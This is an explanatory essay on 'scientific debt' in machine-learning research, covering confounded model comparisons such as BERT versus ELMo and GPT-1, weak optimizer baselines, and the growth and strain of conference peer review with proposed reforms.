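Sculley, Holt and colleagues warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that useful machine learning systems are easy to build quickly but very expensive to maintain. One risk they listed was "undeclared consumers", meaning other programs that use a model's output without its makers knowing, so an engineer who improves the model may break something in another department. Sculley later co-wrote the "winner's curse" paper, which urged authors to run ablations, but the 2015 paper is about maintaining software, not gaps in scientific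 knowledge.

David Robinson, a data scientist at the training company DataCamp, used the phrase "scientific debt" in a 2018 essay on the blog Variance Explained. He meant the shortcuts that companies take in analysing data, such as launching a product without a randomised test. In his invented example, WidgetCorp starts selling to large customers and sees its revenue rise, so it hires salespeople and rebuilds its brand around those customers. Years later an analyst finds that large customers had never brought a better return. Revenue had risen mainly because people buy more widgets in autumn and winter, and partly by chance.

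Robinson did not think such debt was always bad. A growing company cannot test every decision, and some, such as correcting a typing error, do not need an experiment. He recommended revisiting old analyses once more data had arrived. He also quoted a developer who distinguished debt from "just low quality work". The developer counted a shortcut as debt only if people gain something valuable from it, regularly pay interest on it and treat it as a liability they may have to repay in full.

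Scientific debt is easy to confuse with "research debt", which Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, defined as a build-up of missing explanation. An author explains an idea once, but every reader has to make the effort to understand it. If explaining takes a hours and each of N readers needs b hours, the total is

a + bN

If an author spends ten more hours on an explanation and saves 1,000 readers an hour each, the field saves a net 990 hours. But a paper that explains a new method clearly without showing which part produced the gain still adds to scientific debt, though not to research debt.

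Olah and Carter acknowledged that good explanations are rare partly because some researchers benefit from making their work look difficult. They thought a bigger reason was that the field does not treat explanation as a real research contribution, so nobody can build a career on it.

The phrase "scientific debt" has since gained another meaning. In *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software*, Ernst, Awon and colleagues (2026) use it for flaws in scientific programs that might make the results wrong and that programmers admit to in code comments. They labelled 28,680 comments in which programmers from nine projects admitted to various kinds of technical debt.

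### Too many changes at once

Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues (2023) brought the phrase "scientific debt" into the debate about machine-learning papers with *On "Scientific Debt" in NLP*. They presented it as a new term, by analogy with technical debt. Their subject was pre-training, in which developers train a language model on a large amount of ordinary text before fine-tuning it (training it a little further on a particular task).

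Nityasya and colleagues argued that each new pre-trained model differs from the last in too many ways for anyone to explain its success. Researchers usually present a new pre-training objective, the task used to train the model, such as predicting a missing word. But they also tend to use more text, a larger network and the latest tuning techniques. BERT, which Google released in 2018, had up to 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. The later Megatron-BERT had up to 3.9 billion parameters and was trained on 174 gigabytes.

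They compared this to a drug trial in which patients take drug A ten times a day and drug B twice. If the patients on drug A do better, the doctors cannot tell whether A is the better drug or was just taken more often. Similarly, developers cannot tell what to copy if they do not know whether an improvement came from the training objective or from extra training text. This matters most to people working with little computing power, or with languages that have little written text, because they cannot copy everything.

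Nityasya and colleagues gave four reasons why the debt builds up:

- Results vary a great deal with the settings and other details of an experiment, which makes fair comparison difficult.
- Companies keep many models and their training text secret.
- Pre-training is so expensive that few teams can afford to repeat it with one thing changed at a time.
- The field puts so much emphasis on state-of-the-art results that researchers have a reason to spend all their time and computing power on getting them.

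They conceded that when researchers release a better model before they understand it, others can use it and build on it sooner. They therefore did not ask every paper to provide both a record score and a full explanation. They suggested that careful comparisons could follow in separate papers soon after a major result, and asked reviewers to reward those papers even when the comparisons were imperfect.

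### BERT, GPT-1 and ELMo on equal terms

To show what such a comparison might find, Nityasya and colleagues revisited BERT and two models it had outperformed, ELMo and OpenAI's GPT-1. The three models were trained with different objectives. GPT-1 learned to predict each word from the words to its left. ELMo used two networks, one reading left to right and the other right to left. BERT's objective, masked language modelling, hides about 15% of the words and has the network guess them from the words on both sides. In the sentence "The heron stood in the ___ and caught a fish", the words after the gap help with the guess, but a model that reads only left to right cannot use them.

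BERT had other advantages. It learned from more text than ELMo or GPT-1. Like GPT-1, it used the Transformer, a newer network design than ELMo's LSTMs and one that now dominates the field. People could also fine-tune the whole network with BERT and GPT-1, whereas with ELMo they kept the pre-trained network fixed and trained a new one on its output.

Nityasya and colleagues pre-trained all three kinds of model again with the same code, the same 3.3 billion words and a Transformer the size of the smaller BERT model, about 110 million parameters. They used similar amounts of computing power to tune each one, with 42 fine-tuning runs for every task (seven learning rates, two batch sizes and three random seeds). They submitted the version that did best on the validation data to GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Their averages covered eight of its tasks, such as judging whether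 a film review is favourable.

They also changed how ELMo combines its two networks. If p₁ is the probability that the left-to-right network gives to an answer and p₂ is the probability from the right-to-left network, the combined probability is

0.5p₁ + 0.5p₂

For example, if the networks give the correct answer probabilities of 90% and 60%, the combined probability is 75%, and fine-tuning adjusts both networks together to raise it. In early tests, this did about half a point better than the original method.

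The average GLUE scores were as follows:

| Model | Original paper | Re-run, 1 million steps | Re-run, 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 78.0 | 74.8 |
| ELMo (variant in the re-run) | 70.3 | 76.8 | – |
| GPT-1, left to right | 74.4 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| GPT-1 objective, right to left | – | 74.6 | 72.6 |
| One model of each direction, averaged | – | 76.3 | 75.9 |
| Two left-to-right models, averaged | – | 75.6 | – |

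When Nityasya and colleagues gave ELMo more text, the Transformer and whole-network fine-tuning, BERT's lead over it shrank from 8.8 points to 1.2. BERT's new objective could therefore explain only a small part of the original gap, and they credited the rest to these three improvements. GPT-1 had already used the Transformer and whole-network fine-tuning, so they thought it deserved more of the credit than it had received. But they did not test how much each improvement helped on its own, so their experiment resolved only part of the scientific debt.

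The ELMo variant also contains two networks, while BERT contains only one. To approach BERT's performance with ELMo's objective, a developer would have to run both networks, and the results would still be slightly worse. BERT's objective may therefore have been more useful than the 1.2-point gap suggests.

The GPT-1 result is less certain because one of the scores in the average looks wrong. Nityasya and colleagues report that the left-to-right model scored 87.4% on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. That is higher than the largest original BERT's score, and about four points higher than two left-to-right models achieved together. If the true figure were about 82%, close to the right-to-left model's score, the GPT-1 average would fall to about 74.7 and BERT's lead would be 3.3 points instead of 2.6. The lead in the original papers was 4.7 points. The main conclusion,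 about ELMo, does not depend on this number.

When Nityasya and colleagues stopped pre-training after a fifth of the usual steps, BERT's lead over GPT-1 almost disappeared. They suggested that BERT learns more slowly because it is trained to predict only the hidden 15% of words, while GPT-1 is trained to predict every word. A pair of models processing text in opposite directions outperformed BERT by 1.1 points, though training two models takes more computing power.

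Pre-training each model took five days on eight graphics processors. The whole project used 8,700 processor-hours for pre-training and 1,100 for fine-tuning, about as much as training BERT ten times. Even so, it covered only English, one set of tasks and three models that were already old. The three random seeds varied only the fine-tuning, so they do not show how much repeating the pre-training would change the scores. Nityasya and colleagues acknowledged that the gaps might well be different with other settings.

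### Two answers about masked training

By 2025 developers had a new reason to care about BERT's objective. The leading models for searching and classifying text were often converted text generators, which had learned by causal language modelling, GPT-1's objective of predicting the next word. They were also much larger than BERT-style models and had trained on far more text, so nobody knew whether causal training had contributed to their success.

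In July 2025 two teams tried to find out with matched models. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters on the same text in the same order. The project included more than 15,000 fine-tuning and evaluation runs and took 110,000 processor-hours.

Masked training generally did better than causal training on tasks such as classifying sentences and answering questions, but causal models learned faster at first and were less sensitive to the learning rate in fine-tuning. Combining the two worked best. With a fixed amount of pre-training, models that used causal training for the first quarter and masked training for the rest did better than those that used masked training throughout. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also gave further masked training to finished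 models of both kinds. The models that started out causal did as well or better on most kinds of task, so the researchers recommended starting with an existing causal model.

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about conversion in *Seq vs Seq*. They trained pairs of models, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 2 trillion tokens. The models in each pair differed only in their training objective and in whether they could use the words on both sides of a given word. Masked models did better at classification and search, while causal models did better at generating text. On MNLI, a masked model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2%, compared with 88.2% for a causal model with 400 million. Converting the causal models to masked ones with another 50 billion tokens of training improved their search performance, but they still did worse than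 models trained with masking from the start.

Weller and colleagues thought the other team's result came from using only 100 billion tokens, which favours causal training because it learns from every token. Nityasya and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their shortened runs. The length of the conversion relative to the original training may also matter. The other team's longest conversion used about 52 billion tokens, judging by its batch size, which is almost the same as in *Seq vs Seq*. This increased the other team's training text by about 50%, but Weller and colleagues' by only about 2.5%. Both findings could therefore be correct.

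The disagreement shows why scientific debt is hard to clear. Even a careful comparison covers only one range of model sizes and amounts of text, and developers may want to know about another. The two studies still narrowed the question considerably, because the differences between their conditions were known.

### Training speeds that shrank

Researchers have also re-examined optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Most developers of language models use AdamW, a descendant of the Adam method. Inventors of newer optimisers have often claimed that their methods train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. A speedup that large on the largest models could save a company a great deal of money.

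*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It defined an alternative's speed-up as the number of tokens (units of text) AdamW would need to reach the same loss, or prediction error, divided by the number the alternative needed. If the alternative needs 10 billion tokens and AdamW needs 14 billion, the speed-up is 1.4.

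Several earlier papers had tested AdamW with settings from GPT-3, a much larger model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters, so tuning the baseline could explain all of a claimed doubling in speed. Using AdamW's settings for every optimiser was also unfair. For weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights from growing too large, AdamW did best with about 0.1 and a rival called Lion with about 0.6.

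When Wen and colleagues tuned each optimiser separately, the best speed-up was 1.4 times on the smallest models and only 1.1 times on the largest. The inventors of the optimiser Soap had claimed a speed-up of 1.4 times, which was closer to these results than most claims, and they were among the few who had tuned their baseline separately.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, disputed that the speed-up shrinks as models grow. They agreed that a speed-up of about 1.4 times was realistic, but found that it held from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters if researchers adjusted the settings correctly for model size. With the wrong adjustments, the speed-up soon vanished. They estimated that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the computing power needed, so a small tuning error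 can create or hide a speed-up of this size.

Wen and colleagues' method makes this explanation possible. They searched thoroughly for good settings on models with up to about 500 million parameters, then used a formula to predict the best settings at 1.2 billion. They checked the prediction with a full search at that size only for AdamW. If the formula was less accurate for the new optimisers, the comparison would have been unfair to them, the reverse of the bias in the earlier papers. The teams also trained on different text and for different lengths of time, so tuning may not explain the whole disagreement, but neither team found evidence for a doubling in speed.

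### Who pays, and what the interest is

The programmers Cunningham described later had to work with their own messy code. In research, the people who benefit from a shortcut are often not the ones who deal with its consequences. The BERT team received the credit for the model's success, while Nityasya and colleagues, two of whom had no institution, did the work of finding out where much of that success came from. In this respect scientific debt is more like pollution than a loan, because it burdens other researchers without their agreement. Researchers who do not expect to do the later work themselves have little reason to take fewer shortcuts.

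In scientific debt, the principal is a missing experiment and the interest is whatever people waste before somebody runs it. Nityasya and colleagues pointed to an expensive mistake in the design of language models. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for spending a larger computing budget, and developers built ever-larger models in response. Two years later, experiments at DeepMind showed that developers should also have been increasing the amount of training text. Smaller models trained on more text then outperformed much larger ones. This is good evidence that careful experiments can save money, but not a clear example of scientific debt, since the 2020 rule also came from systematic experiments.

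Distrust is another form of interest on scientific debt. Wen and colleagues argued that poor comparisons had undermined confidence in new optimisers and limited their use. If Qiu and colleagues are right, developers who ignored the exaggerated claims and stayed with AdamW may have used about 40% more computing power than necessary. Weak baselines would then have harmed even people who never believed the results.

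Nobody has added up these costs for machine learning the way Hill and Stein did for badly measured protein structures, and nobody has measured the value of getting better models sooner. Without both figures, it is impossible to say whether the field has taken on too much debt. The debt does not always grow. An experiment on a model the size of BERT gets cheaper as computers do, so a laboratory that waits may pay less than one that runs it immediately.

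### Accidental and abandoned debts

Unlike most people who borrow money, authors may take on scientific debt without knowing that they have left a question open. The inventors of the optimiser Sophia, for example, had tuned the learning rate of AdamW, the optimiser they compared it with. But according to Wen and colleagues, the inventors' program did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Sophia offered no significant speed-up on models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

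This was not debt by the test that Robinson quoted, because nobody chose the shortcut or treated it as a liability. It burdened later researchers just as much as a deliberate shortcut would have. The difference matters more for prevention, because better rewards for careful work might persuade an author who knowingly skips an ablation to run it, but they would not help an author find a mistake in the program that shuffles the text.

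Some debts may also never need to be repaid. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) discuss a related problem, the checking that researchers still have to do on AI-produced work. They argue that an unchecked idea is harmless while everyone treats it as provisional, and becomes a debt only when someone bases a later claim or decision on it. They add that research would halt if people tried to verify everything.

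On this view, nobody needs to explain the success of a method that everyone has abandoned. Few people now need to know exactly why the original ELMo lost to BERT. But a question can still matter after people stop using the model that raised it, as the choice between masked and causal training does. BERT itself is also still widely used, and Weller and colleagues report 90 million downloads of its standard version in March 2025 alone. Researchers choosing which scientific debts to address could therefore concentrate on methods that many people still use and on questions that will also affect the next model.

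### How far publication pressure explains the debt

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting overstatement automatically, linked scientific debt to publish or perish. It said that pressure to publish quickly can lead authors to accumulate the debt by putting speed before rigour, and cited Nityasya and colleagues for the term.

Nityasya and colleagues had been more cautious about the cause. Their four reasons do not include jobs, promotion or the number of papers a researcher needs. The closest is their observation that researchers with limited computing power have more incentive to improve their own method, top a leaderboard and publish than to tune the baselines. This is pressure to win, which company researchers can feel as strongly as doctoral students do.

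The other reasons Nityasya and colleagues gave could produce the same scientific debt without any pressure to publish. A team with permanent jobs might still be unable to afford ten extra pre-training runs. When a company releases a model without publishing its technical details, outsiders have even less chance of finding out why it works. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 as examples of this secrecy, and attributed its growth to the models' increasing commercial value.

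## The growth of the conferences and the strain on peer review, 2014 to 2026

In 2018 Lipton and Steinhardt attributed careless reviewing partly to the growth of machine learning. Paper Copilot's *iclr statistics*, an unofficial tally, lists 1,013 submissions to ICLR that year and 19,525 in 2026. This growth is easy to document, but it is much harder to show that it has given authors more to gain from exaggerating.

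The NeurIPS figures below cover only the main programme and come from the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*. The ICLR counts come from a fact sheet published by ICLR. *How reviewers used LLMs at ICML 2026* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of main-track papers at ICML, and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) gives a total of over 24,000 papers for the whole conference. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports AAAI's total secondhand.

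| Conference | Earlier count | Latest count | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 2.3 times in five years |
| ICLR | 11,603 (2025) | 19,525 (2026) | 1.7 times in one year |
| AAAI | about half as many (2025) | nearly 29,000 (2026) | about 2 times in one year |
| ICML | – | 23,918 (2026) | – |

ICLR 2027 may have received about 60,000 submissions. Hiemstra (2026), a computer scientist, gave that figure on social media in October, with a screenshot in which the AI researcher Denny Zhou said that ICLR 2027 had more submissions than all previous ICLRs combined. The count is unofficial, and early totals can shrink. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) repeated a news report that NeurIPS 2025 had received over 27,000 submissions, but its organisers counted 21,575 valid ones. If ICLR's figure shrank in the same proportion, about 48,000 would remain, two and a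 half times the ICLR 2026 total.

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, tried to separate growth in the number of researchers from growth in output per researcher. They used a public database of computer science departments and counted a professor who works in n areas as 1/n of a person in each. Over about a decade, the number of AI professors nearly doubled. Papers per professor also doubled, to more than 4.5 a year, over twice the rate in the rest of computer science. The two increases contributed about equally to a roughly fourfold rise in papers. Papers per professor could have risen without anyone writing faster if each professor supervised more students.

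A few prolific authors cannot explain the growth in submissions. The most prolific author at ICLR 2025 appeared on 42 submissions, but nobody was first author on more than seven, and the hundredth most prolific first author had only three. In *Want Better ML Reviews?*, Zhong (2026) uses these figures to argue that the problem lies with the many ordinary authors, who lose almost nothing by submitting a paper too early or resubmitting a flawed one.

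### Finding enough reviewers

ICLR had 68% more submissions in 2026 than in 2025 but only 18% more reviewers, so the number of submissions per reviewer rose by about 40%. It nearly doubled the number of area chairs, from 823 to 1,634. But the number of senior area chairs, who oversee the area chairs' recommendations, rose only from 71 to 79, so each was responsible for an average of 247 submissions, up from 163.

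AAAI instead dealt with the shortage by tripling its committee to 28,000 people. Submissions doubled, so the average load must have fallen. But at least two thirds of the members cannot have served the year before, when the committee was a third of the size.

NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs in 2025. To find enough area chairs, it relied more on people who nominated themselves, and more of the chairs were new to the job. Its programme chairs acknowledged that recruiting on this scale makes decisions noisier. They added that people now enter the field from areas as different as statistical physics and psychology, so even an experienced reviewer may know little about a new topic. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) found that about 17% of the top 20 research keywords at a major AI conference change each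 year.

ICLR also found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on its reviewing committee. The organisers think a fast-growing field may have too few experts to review everything that newcomers want to publish.

Inexperienced reviewers can write good reviews. In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020), Ivan Stelmakh and colleagues recruited a small group whom ICML would not normally have invited, and guided them through the review process. Senior committee members rated the novices' reviews more highly than those of ICML's usual reviewers. However, the researchers had selected the novices carefully, which is difficult for a conference that needs thousands of new reviewers within weeks.

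### How overload could reward exaggeration

Suppose a reviewer has an evening to assess the bird student's paper. The reviewer can't re-run the baseline with forty combinations of settings in that time, but can read the abstract, notice that the layer is new and see that 81% is a record. If many reviewers work this way, the student gains by calling the method a significant advance and loses nothing by leaving out the ablation. This argument assumes that reviewers are short of time, rely on superficial signs, and give better marks to papers that make bolder claims.

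Reviewers' shortage of time is the easiest part of the strain to document. In its retrospective on 2026, ICLR reported that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each, and many of them had their own papers under review. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that even a diligent reviewer has only a few weeks, but finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes much longer. The critique of min-p sampling, for example, came from three months of work.

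Experiments also show that reviewers use shortcuts, though not necessarily the ones in this argument. In *Prior and Prejudice* (2021), Stelmakh and colleagues had 133 students and recent graduates review 19 papers. They told a random subset of the reviewers that another conference had already rejected the paper they were reviewing. On average, these reviewers scored the paper 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than the others did. An earlier rejection is some evidence about quality, so using it is not irrational, but doing so lets one committee's mistake influence the next.

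Length can also impress people. Alexander Goldberg and colleagues, in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), padded some NeurIPS 2022 reviews with uninformative text and asked people involved in the conference to rate them. The padded reviews scored higher than the originals. The raters were judging reviews, not papers, but they included reviewers and area chairs, who might make the same mistake with a long appendix.

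The closest experiment on abstracts comes from outside machine learning. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge research abstracts, some of which contained an irrelevant equation. On average, they rated the research higher when the equation was included. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not show this effect, so it may not apply to most machine-learning reviewers.

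Some reviewers save time by using AI. At ICML 2026, one group of reviewers was barred from using large language models (LLMs), and another was allowed limited use. Dudík reports that in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of the others admitted a prohibited use. Only 1,486 people answered, at a conference with 17,000 reviewers, so these percentages may not hold for all reviewers. They also don't measure how much of the judging reviewers left to LLMs.

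ICML's organisers randomly moved 1,686 papers from the permissive policy to the strict one and compared them with 15,191 that stayed. Acceptance decisions and scores were almost the same in both groups. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and readers rated them slightly higher, partly because of their length. The comparison suggests that the choice of policy had little effect on decisions and scores, but it is less informative about the effect of using AI because many reviewers ignored the strict policy's ban.

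Evidence that reviewers favour novelty and records comes mainly from people who run or study the conferences. In NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the organisers of Pineau's reproducibility challenge say that the field's usual standard of novelty does not easily reward reproducibility studies, because they offer no new design and beat no record. Zhong argues that overloaded senior area chairs rely more on reviewers' numerical scores. This is plausible for a chair overseeing 247 submissions, but Zhong does not measure it.

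The last part of the argument, that bolder claims get higher review scores, has the least support. A conference could test it by giving two groups of reviewers the same paper, with a bold abstract for one group and a modest one for the other. None of the experiments above did this. They make it likely that superficial features influence reviewers, but they do not show that exaggeration is one of those features or that its influence has increased.

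### Two committees judge the same papers

If growth had made reviewing much more careless, decisions would probably have become more arbitrary. NeurIPS has twice measured how arbitrary its decisions are by sending some papers to two independent committees. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014. Alina Beygelzimer, Yann Dauphin, Percy Liang and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan repeated it in 2021 and reported the results in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*.

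| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers sent to both committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement if decisions were random | 39% | 35% |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee would have overturned | 49% | 51% |

The fourth row needs some explanation. In 2021 each committee accepted about 23% of the papers. If both had chosen at random, the chance that exactly one of them accepted a given paper would have been

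2 × 0.23 × 0.77 ≈ 35%

In both years, the committees disagreed only about two thirds as often as random committees would have, but each would still have rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. In 2021, one committee even rejected more than half the papers that the other chose for a spotlight, an honour for especially good work.

Submissions increased more than fivefold between the experiments, but decisions did not become more arbitrary. Reviewing was already very inconsistent when the conference was much smaller. This counts against the simplest complaint about growth, that it overwhelmed a system that used to work well.

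The result does not rule out a subtler decline in review quality. Two committees can agree because both checked the experiments or because the same confident abstract impressed them both. If reviewers came to rely more on superficial signs that everyone reads the same way, their decisions might even become more consistent. The second experiment also took place before submissions more than doubled again, so it does not show what has happened since 2021.

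In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 papers' review scores with their later citations. Among accepted papers, scores were unrelated to citations over the next seven years. Among rejected papers, many of which appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the committee had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at identifying the best ones. This is evidence that a high score in 2014 did not predict influence, but citations are a doubtful guide to rigour because an exaggerated paper may attract many.

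### How NeurIPS made 21,575 decisions

The NeurIPS chairs of 2025 described calibration, their attempt to apply the same standard across the conference. When reviewers disagreed with each other or with the area chair, the programme chairs often looked for agreement between the area chair and the senior area chair. Area chairs sometimes argued successfully for a paper the reviewers disliked. In other cases they pointed out a serious fault the reviewers had missed, and the conference rejected the paper despite its high scores.

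This gives somebody a second chance to notice an unfair baseline, but authors could not always answer an objection an area chair raised after the discussion ended. The programme chairs said that letting all authors reply would have taken weeks the conference did not have.

They also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or criticised the paper in the private discussion. An area chair who looked only at the final scores would wrongly think that the authors had answered the criticism.

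Fraud has made calibration more difficult. The NeurIPS organisers gave less weight to reviewers' bids for papers they wanted to review, and relied more on matching software, because of concern about fake accounts and groups of researchers who arrange to favour one another's papers. They suspect that this change sent some papers to less suitable reviewers.

During the review process for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that handles the conference's submissions, and released the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed. The organisers reset every review score to what it had been before the discussion began and assigned new area chairs, who had to judge how the discussions would have ended.

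NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, or 24.5% of submissions, a rate its chairs call similar to previous years. They also say that limited space had a negligible effect on decisions, because the number of accepted papers was well below the venue's capacity. Zhong disagrees, arguing that senior area chairs have had to reject good papers to save space, and cites public complaints from two who served at NeurIPS. Some senior area chairs may have felt this pressure during the process even if the final total was below capacity.

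ICLR's published acceptance rate fell from about 40% in 2017 to 32% in 2025 and 27% in 2026. The 2026 rate counts every valid submission, including 5,042 that their authors withdrew. ICLR accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision that year.

### The odds over several rounds

A rejected paper can go to another conference within weeks. Suppose it has a 25% chance of acceptance each time and every decision is independent. Its chance of getting in somewhere within three rounds is

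1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%

Now suppose a researcher has time to write either three quick papers, each with a 25% chance, or one careful paper with a 45% chance. In a single round, the quick papers bring an average of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 acceptances and the careful one brings 0.45. The careful paper would need a 75% chance just to draw level. The advantage grows if the author resubmits rejected papers:

| Strategy | Acceptances after one round | Acceptances after three rounds | Submissions over three rounds |
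|---|---|---|---|
| Three quick papers | 0.75 | 1.73 | 6.9 |
| One careful paper | 0.45 | 0.83 | 1.9 |

A researcher who writes quick papers gets about twice as many acceptances as one who spends longer on each paper, but makes nearly four times as many submissions. At four reviews per submission, that means about 28 reviews instead of 7, and other people do most of them.

Bold wording could help a paper more over repeated submissions than it does in any one review. In a hypothetical case where an inflated abstract raised a quickly written paper's chance of acceptance from 25% to 30% per round, its chance of being accepted within three rounds would rise from 58% to 66%. The benefit would disappear if reviewers marked papers down for exaggeration.

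Committees' decisions are correlated, because a paper that looks weak to one is likely to look weak to the next. In the 2021 experiment, each committee accepted about 23% of all the papers but only about 15% of those the other had rejected. At these rates, an author who submitted an unchanged paper to both in turn would have had about a 34% chance of acceptance, compared with 40% if the decisions had been independent. Resubmitting still helps a great deal, and a revised paper should do better than an unchanged one.

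The example also assumes that every acceptance is worth the same, whatever the paper contains. But an employer who reads a candidate's best work might prefer the careful paper, and so might researchers looking for a method to use. The arithmetic shows why counting papers could encourage haste, but it doesn't show how many authors choose their projects by such a calculation.

### Rewards for better reviews

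Kim and colleagues and Zhong both want to change what reviewers gain or lose by reviewing well. Kim and colleagues partly blame "publish or perish" for the flood of submissions, and say that some authors submit incomplete work just to get free advice. They do not think conferences can fix this by changing peer review. They focus instead on reviewers, who can damage an author's prospects with a careless report at no risk to themselves.

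Under their proposal, authors would first see only a review's summary of the paper, list of strengths and questions. They would rate how well the reviewer had understood the paper and how constructive the questions were before seeing the weaknesses and the score. Area chairs could consult a reviewer's average rating across several papers, and good reviewers would earn digital badges to display on their academic profiles. Authors would also receive a review written by an LLM, labelled as such, to help them recognise reviewers who had relied entirely on an LLM.

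Hiding a reviewer's score from authors while they rate the review should reduce retaliation, because Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rate reviews more favourably when the reviewers recommend accepting their papers. Kim and colleagues also expect some reviewers to pad the list of strengths to please authors, and suggest a length limit. They would exempt reviewers from ratings if a paper had few strengths to describe, and require authors to justify any accusation that a reviewer had used AI.

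The plan encourages courtesy more than rigour. A reviewer who noticed that the bird student had not tuned the baseline would probably list this as a weakness, which the student would see only after rating the review. The student might even give a higher rating to a reviewer who simply believed the abstract. Area chairs would have to reward the reviewer who found the problem.

Zhong proposes a currency called OpenReview Points, which researchers could earn and spend at several conferences. Reviewers might earn one point for a standard review and two for an emergency review, and outstanding reviewers might earn three more. Five points would let a reviewer decline an assignment, 50 would get an extra expert opinion on a disputed paper, and 100 would cover conference registration. Poor reviewers could lose points.

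This would allow smaller penalties than conferences use now. In 2025, CVPR rejected 19 otherwise acceptable papers because one of their authors had been a highly irresponsible reviewer, and NeurIPS reversed decisions in 11 similar cases. Zhong argues that organisers can use such a harsh punishment only when the evidence is indisputable, as when a reviewer abandons the job. It does not deter a reviewer who writes "needs more experiments" on every paper. Zhong also opposes making every qualified author review, because people who lack time or the right expertise will do the minimum.

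The suggested point values show how hard it would be to reward quality. A reviewer who wrote eight hasty reviews would earn eight points, one more than a reviewer who wrote four and won the award. Free registration would require 100 ordinary reviews, or 25 conferences at four reviews each. Organisers could change the point values, but somebody would still have to decide which reviews were good, and people tend to overrate long ones. The scheme could also be unfair, because established researchers would have more points to use on a second opinion than a student with a first paper.

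### Smaller meetings and rolling deadlines

Chen and colleagues propose breaking up the conferences into regional meetings of perhaps 50 to 200 people, connected by an online network. A single worldwide system of peer review would accept papers throughout the year. Researchers would no longer have to rush a paper to meet an annual deadline or fly across the world to present it.

They estimate that first authors' flights to NeurIPS 2024 produced 8,254 tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than the host city of Vancouver emits in a day. They also examined 405 Reddit discussions of conferences and classified over 71% as negative, with 35% mentioning terms related to mental health. People often go to Reddit to complain, so these percentages do not measure the mood of researchers in general.

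Regional meetings would reduce travel and ease the shortage of seats. They might not improve reviewing, since the same papers would need the same number of expert readers. Rolling deadlines might help by spreading the work over the year and letting authors finish an ablation before submitting. But they would also let authors resubmit sooner, and universities could go on counting acceptances as before.

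### A place to publish refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that pre-publication peer review can be fixed, because good reviewers are scarce and have little reason to do more. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, they propose making it easier to correct papers after publication. Conferences would create a track for work that disputes published claims, link each critique to the paper it challenges and invite the original authors to take part in the review.

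The largest conferences, they say, have no editorial board that can withdraw a flawed paper and no standard way to attach a correction. Critics often turn to blogs or social media, where the outcome of an argument may depend on who has more followers. Formal critiques can also get little attention. The journal *Distill* published a response to a well-known paper on images that fool classifiers, and it received about 2% as many citations as the original. A paper on the Doc2Vec method had nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors had said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible.

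One objection to a special track for critiques is that the main programme already accepts important ones, such as Santurkar and colleagues' test of batch normalisation. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that critiques are harder to publish than new methods because reviewers are often indifferent to the work being criticised. Another objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile attacks. Schaeffer and colleagues would therefore require critics to address a paper's central claims and to write about the research, not the researchers. These rules would make such attacks less likely, but junior researchers might still hesitate to criticise people who could later judge their job applications.

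In 2026, NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track. The challenge, which began at ICLR in 2018, now also invites studies that test whether a claim holds in new settings. The organisers say a careful study that fails to reproduce a result is as valuable as one that confirms it.

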